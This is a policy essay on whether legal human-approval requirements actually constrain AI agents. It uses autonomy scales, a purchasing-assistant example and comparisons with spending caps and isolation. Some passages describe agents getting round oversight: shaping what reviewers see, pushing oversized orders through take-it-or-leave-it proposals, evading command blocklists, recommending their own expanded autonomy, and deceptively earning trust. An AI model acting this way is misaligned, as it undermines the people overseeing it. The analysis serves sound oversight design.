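Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example is a good argument for keeping a person who can say no, but those people had information that did not come from the faulty system. An employee who sees only an agent's request is much less able to catch an error.

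### Five roles for the user

The most useful scale for an approval law comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show the differences, they give the same agent the same job at every level, a study of generative AI's effect on the US economy:

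| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
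| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply a password, or confirm or reject a proposal |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the log or switch the agent off |

The approver, the user's role at level 4, is the second-weakest role. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user needs from the report. At level 4, it has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. If the user says no, it offers other formats.

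Feng and colleagues consider level 4 ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise. An approval law would do almost the opposite by requiring approval where the stakes are highest and accepting an approver as sufficient. However, agents at lower levels also ask for approval. At level 1, the agent acts on its suggestions only after the user agrees. A legal approval requirement would therefore allow levels 1 to 4 for high-impact actions and exclude only level 5.

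Some AI companies' safety frameworks test whether a model can earn money by itself. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can do so alone carries similar risks to one that needs only "a simple approval" from its user. That is right for a test of what a system could do with a willing user, but it does not show that approval is worthless when the user might refuse.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own agents by risk, adopts these levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. It traces such scales to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulation can be based on a scale.

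A regulator would have to choose among several scales of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales that grade a system by the tasks it can perform with scales that grade it by its role or its user's role. Requiring approval does not change what a system can do, so it would not change the system's grade on the first kind of scale. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an organisation assesses what an agent can do, then decides separately how much autonomy to allow it.

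### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it operates at, say, level 3 and no higher. That body would run its own tests before issuing a digital certificate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so a change to any of them could invalidate it. Because an AI office assistant can gain a new tool in a few clicks, many certificates would not last long.

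The proposed test starts with the agent working alone. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent of tasks. An agent that reaches it alone is at level 5. An agent that completes only 50 percent alone but 85 percent when a person answers its requests for approval is at level 4. If the agent still fails with that help, the person gets more involved in each round until it passes.

If the test were used for an approval law, its result would depend on whether the testers left the approval gate on. A capable purchasing assistant would reach level 5 with the gate off, because it would finish alone, but only level 4 with the gate on, because it would stop at the first large order. The test also measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while a regulator wants to know whether the agent can proceed without permission. A better test would have the person refuse approval, then check whether the agent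 got the same result some other way.

### What a gate leaves free

By the time a request for approval reaches the employee, the agent has already gathered information, made a plan, discarded alternatives and decided what to present. Few products require approval for any of these steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Some coding tools asked for approval before editing files or running commands, but four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

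An agent that gathers information determines which options the approving employee sees. If an AI purchasing assistant searches only suppliers that advertise online, the employee will not learn about a cheaper workshop across town. Even an accurate approval screen won't reveal the workshop, because it shows only the order the agent proposes.

How an option is described can matter as much as the option itself. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's argument, suggests that a tool should keep the search for an answer separate from how it presents the answer. If one process optimises both, it can also use the wording to get the result. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports a related objection from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a summary may leave out the drawback a person would care about.

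An agent may also recommend more freedom for itself without wanting it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every available resource, including the AI itself. If the employee asks how to cut purchasing costs, the assistant might correctly answer that the company should let it place orders directly. If the employee approves that change, the assistant will no longer need approval for its orders.

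*The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a personal contribution to a European Commission forum, describes how an approval requirement can leave a person formally in charge while the agent effectively decides. The essay calls this "agency laundering". The causes include the design of the approval prompt, its timing and how much work is already done, any of which can make refusal impractical. Valente would also require approval each time an agent creates another agent, because the new agent can act on the user's authority in ways the user never considered.

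Ungated steps can also do harm in combination, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, even if nobody splits a large action to avoid a threshold.

### 200 steps and one approval

Suppose a company asks its purchasing assistant to find a new supplier of metal parts. There are 64 possible suppliers. The assistant takes 200 steps that need no approval, then asks an employee to approve an order for 10,000 parts at $4.10 each:

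| Steps | What the assistant does | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | Finds the 64 suppliers and reads their websites | What the company knows about each one |
| 91–120 | Rules out 52 on price, distance or missing certificates | Which qualities matter |
| 121–160 | Asks the other 12 for quotes | What outsiders learn about the company's plans |
| 161–190 | Negotiates with three and lets the other offers expire | Which alternatives remain |
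| 191–200 | Drafts an order with one supplier | The price, quantity and terms |

Counting bits of information gives a rough measure of the employee's share of the decision. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. Choosing among the 65 possible outcomes (an order with one of the 64 suppliers, or no order) takes log₂ 65, or about 6 bits, so the employee's answer supplies at most a sixth of the decision. If the employee approves 93 percent of such requests, the rate Anthropic reported in March 2026 for permission prompts in Claude Code, the answer carries about 0.37 bits on average, or 6 percent of the decision.

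This measure understates the employee's role in two ways. It treats all outcomes as equally important, but a refusal that stops a fraudulent order may matter more than everything the agent did. It also ignores the original instruction, which can settle much of the result in advance. A request for the cheapest certified supplier within 200 miles leaves the agent far fewer choices than "find us a new supplier." Even so, the agent has decided almost everything about the order by the time the employee decides whether to place it.

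The timing makes the problem worse because, by step 200, the other offers have expired and the current supplier may have heard that the company is leaving. A refusal at that point could leave the factory without parts, while a refusal at step 90 would have done almost no harm.

Asking the employee questions earlier would fix this, but adding more approvals at the end would not. The employee could set the criteria before the assistant rules anyone out, then choose among the three finalists while their offers are still open. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the employee would be a consultant for part of the job. Earlier questions need not slow the work down. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) cites a study in which confirmation partway through a task cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

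### When a gate does bind

An approval requirement limits an agent only if five conditions hold: every way of taking the action requires approval, the agent cannot change which actions count as high-impact, the reviewer sees the actual action, the reviewer can refuse without much effort or penalty, and the action does not proceed until the reviewer approves it. If each condition held for 90 percent of high-impact actions, and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold for only 59 percent (0.9^5).

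Complete mediation, the first of these, is difficult because of how developers connect agents to tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index supported. According to Ou, the November 2025 version required applications to get the user's consent before using any tool, but stated that the protocol could not enforce this. Each developer therefore decides whether to build an approval gate. Ou also cites a warning from security staff at the chipmaker Nvidia that once an agent starts another program, the application can no longer monitor what that program does. Approving one script can then allow any number of actions that nobody approved, unless the operating system restricts them.

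If an agent or an attacker can influence how actions are classified, they can exempt a dangerous action from approval. Under the same protocol, a tool's maker can label it as read-only or destructive, but applications should not rely on these labels for security because the maker may be dishonest. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. Ou describes one in the coding tool Cursor that people could evade by disguising a command in any of four ways. The feature was then due to be removed.

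When the display shows the agent's description of an action instead of the action itself, the employee may be approving something that never happens. Even an exact copy of the tool call for the supplier order would leave out the expired offers, so the employee needs a way to check those without asking the agent.

The worse the consequences of refusal are for the reviewer, the further an agent can move the result from what the reviewer wants. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this problem for public budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official who can make voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer can get a larger budget than most of them want, because voters compare the offer with what happens if they refuse it.

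An agent's proposal can work the same way. Suppose the assistant's vendor earns a commission and has trained it to propose the largest order an employee will accept. The employee wants 1,000 parts and considers a surplus as bad as a shortage of the same size. If refusing the proposal means getting no parts, the employee will accept up to 2,000. If a standing order would still deliver 600 after a refusal, the employee will accept up to 1,400. If the employee can change the number on the screen, they will order 1,000. All three cases require the employee's approval, but that requirement keeps the order to the amount the employee wants only in the last case.

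People also need a way to stop an agent after it has started working. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that could act autonomously had none.

Under refusal by default, the agent should not place the order if the employee doesn't answer, the connection drops, the approval software crashes, or the action fits no category. If the order goes through in any of these cases, the agent is acting autonomously with nobody watching.

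### Limits that work without a reviewer

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is its capacity to carry out intentional actions and depends largely on its tools. A program that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can use email, files and payments but keeps checking with its user has low autonomy and high agency. Requiring approval restricts autonomy, whereas removing a permission, capping spending or isolating the agent restricts what it could do unsupervised.

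The difference shows when an attacker takes over the purchasing assistant and tries to place ten fraudulent orders of $4,000 each:

| Control | Average loss | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, if the reviewer catches 60% | $16,000 | The reviewer's time |
| Approval, if the reviewer catches 14% | $34,400 | The reviewer's time |
| Spending cap of $5,000 a month, enforced by the bank | $4,000 | Larger orders |
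| No permission to place orders | $0 | All ordering by the assistant |
| Isolation from outside networks | $0 | Ordering, and live prices |

The cap's result does not depend on how tired anyone is. Adding approval to it would help little here, because a reviewer with a 60 percent catch rate will almost certainly let through at least one of the ten orders, and the cap allows only one. Approval would help more if the cap were larger.

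These limits have their own gaps. A spending cap doesn't protect the price list, and somebody has to set it sensibly. Some work can't be isolated, as Ou points out, because emails, payments and requests to other companies' services have to reach the real world. The $41,000 parts order would also exceed the cap. Approval suits that case because a person could raise the cap once, for one supplier and one sum, and the bank would enforce the new limit whatever the agent did next.

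Developers do not seem to be making full use of these options. Only 8 of the 30 products in the index had documented limits on their tools' permissions and actions, and 9 had some form of documented isolation. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, so the real numbers may be higher.

### Usefulness and earned trust

Supporters of approval gates can reply that a purchasing assistant is of little use without permission to buy anything. A gate lets the assistant place orders while a person can still stop a bad one. It also produces a record, so the company can start by requiring approval for everything and relax the requirement as the agent proves reliable. Ou describes a manufacturing system introduced in four stages, in which agents first only read data, then gave advice, then carried out controlled commands and finally ran the process themselves.

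The first half of this reply is convincing for actions that the agent's job requires. The second half needs better evidence than most companies will have. A record of 500 approvals is weak evidence that the actions were safe if reviewers approved them without looking. Even with perfect checking, a company would need about 30,000 actions without a failure to show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. It would have to start again, at least in part, whenever the vendor changed the model.

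A deceptive agent would also produce a good record. Feng and colleagues leave open how to detect an agent that gradually leads an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Competition may lead firms to remove approval steps before anyone has that evidence. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trading system in which human oversight takes up half the time of each decision, so faster software can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, oversight accounts for more of the remaining delay, and a firm gains more by removing it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intended.

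Both arguments count against relying on companies to stick with tools voluntarily. They count less against a legal duty, because a firm that requires human approval loses much less if its competitors must require it too.

### Approval as a duty and as a classification test

A legal duty to get approval does limit an agent's autonomy, but only over the action that needs approval and only as far as the five conditions hold. The parts order cannot go out until an employee agrees, and this restricts the agent even if the employee had little to do with choosing the supplier. A legislator who wants people to choose the supplier would have to require their involvement earlier, because the usual wording requires approval only before the action and lets the agent do everything in the first 200 steps without it.

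Requiring approval is a poor test of whether a product is a tool or an agent. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. When Staufer and colleagues examined it, actions required approval by default, but agents that started automatically, for instance after a change in a database, could run in the background without approval. They placed Breeze at autonomy levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing an agent and at level 5 once the agent was running on automatic triggers. A test based on approval would therefore classify the same software as a tool for one customer and an agent for another.

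Aguirre proposes judging a system by what it could do after small changes. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this stricter liability if their system was "passive", meaning that it had very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". A related definition treats a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it work without much oversight. A purchasing assistant would not qualify as passive if users could turn off its confirmation step in the settings.

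The drawback of this test is that few capable systems would pass it. A developer can connect a model that only answers questions to a mail server in an afternoon, and Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is a reason to classify products by their abilities and access, without exempting those that have an approval button. A regulator could still require fewer other safeguards for a product with the button, provided that those safeguards apply again if the button is switched off.
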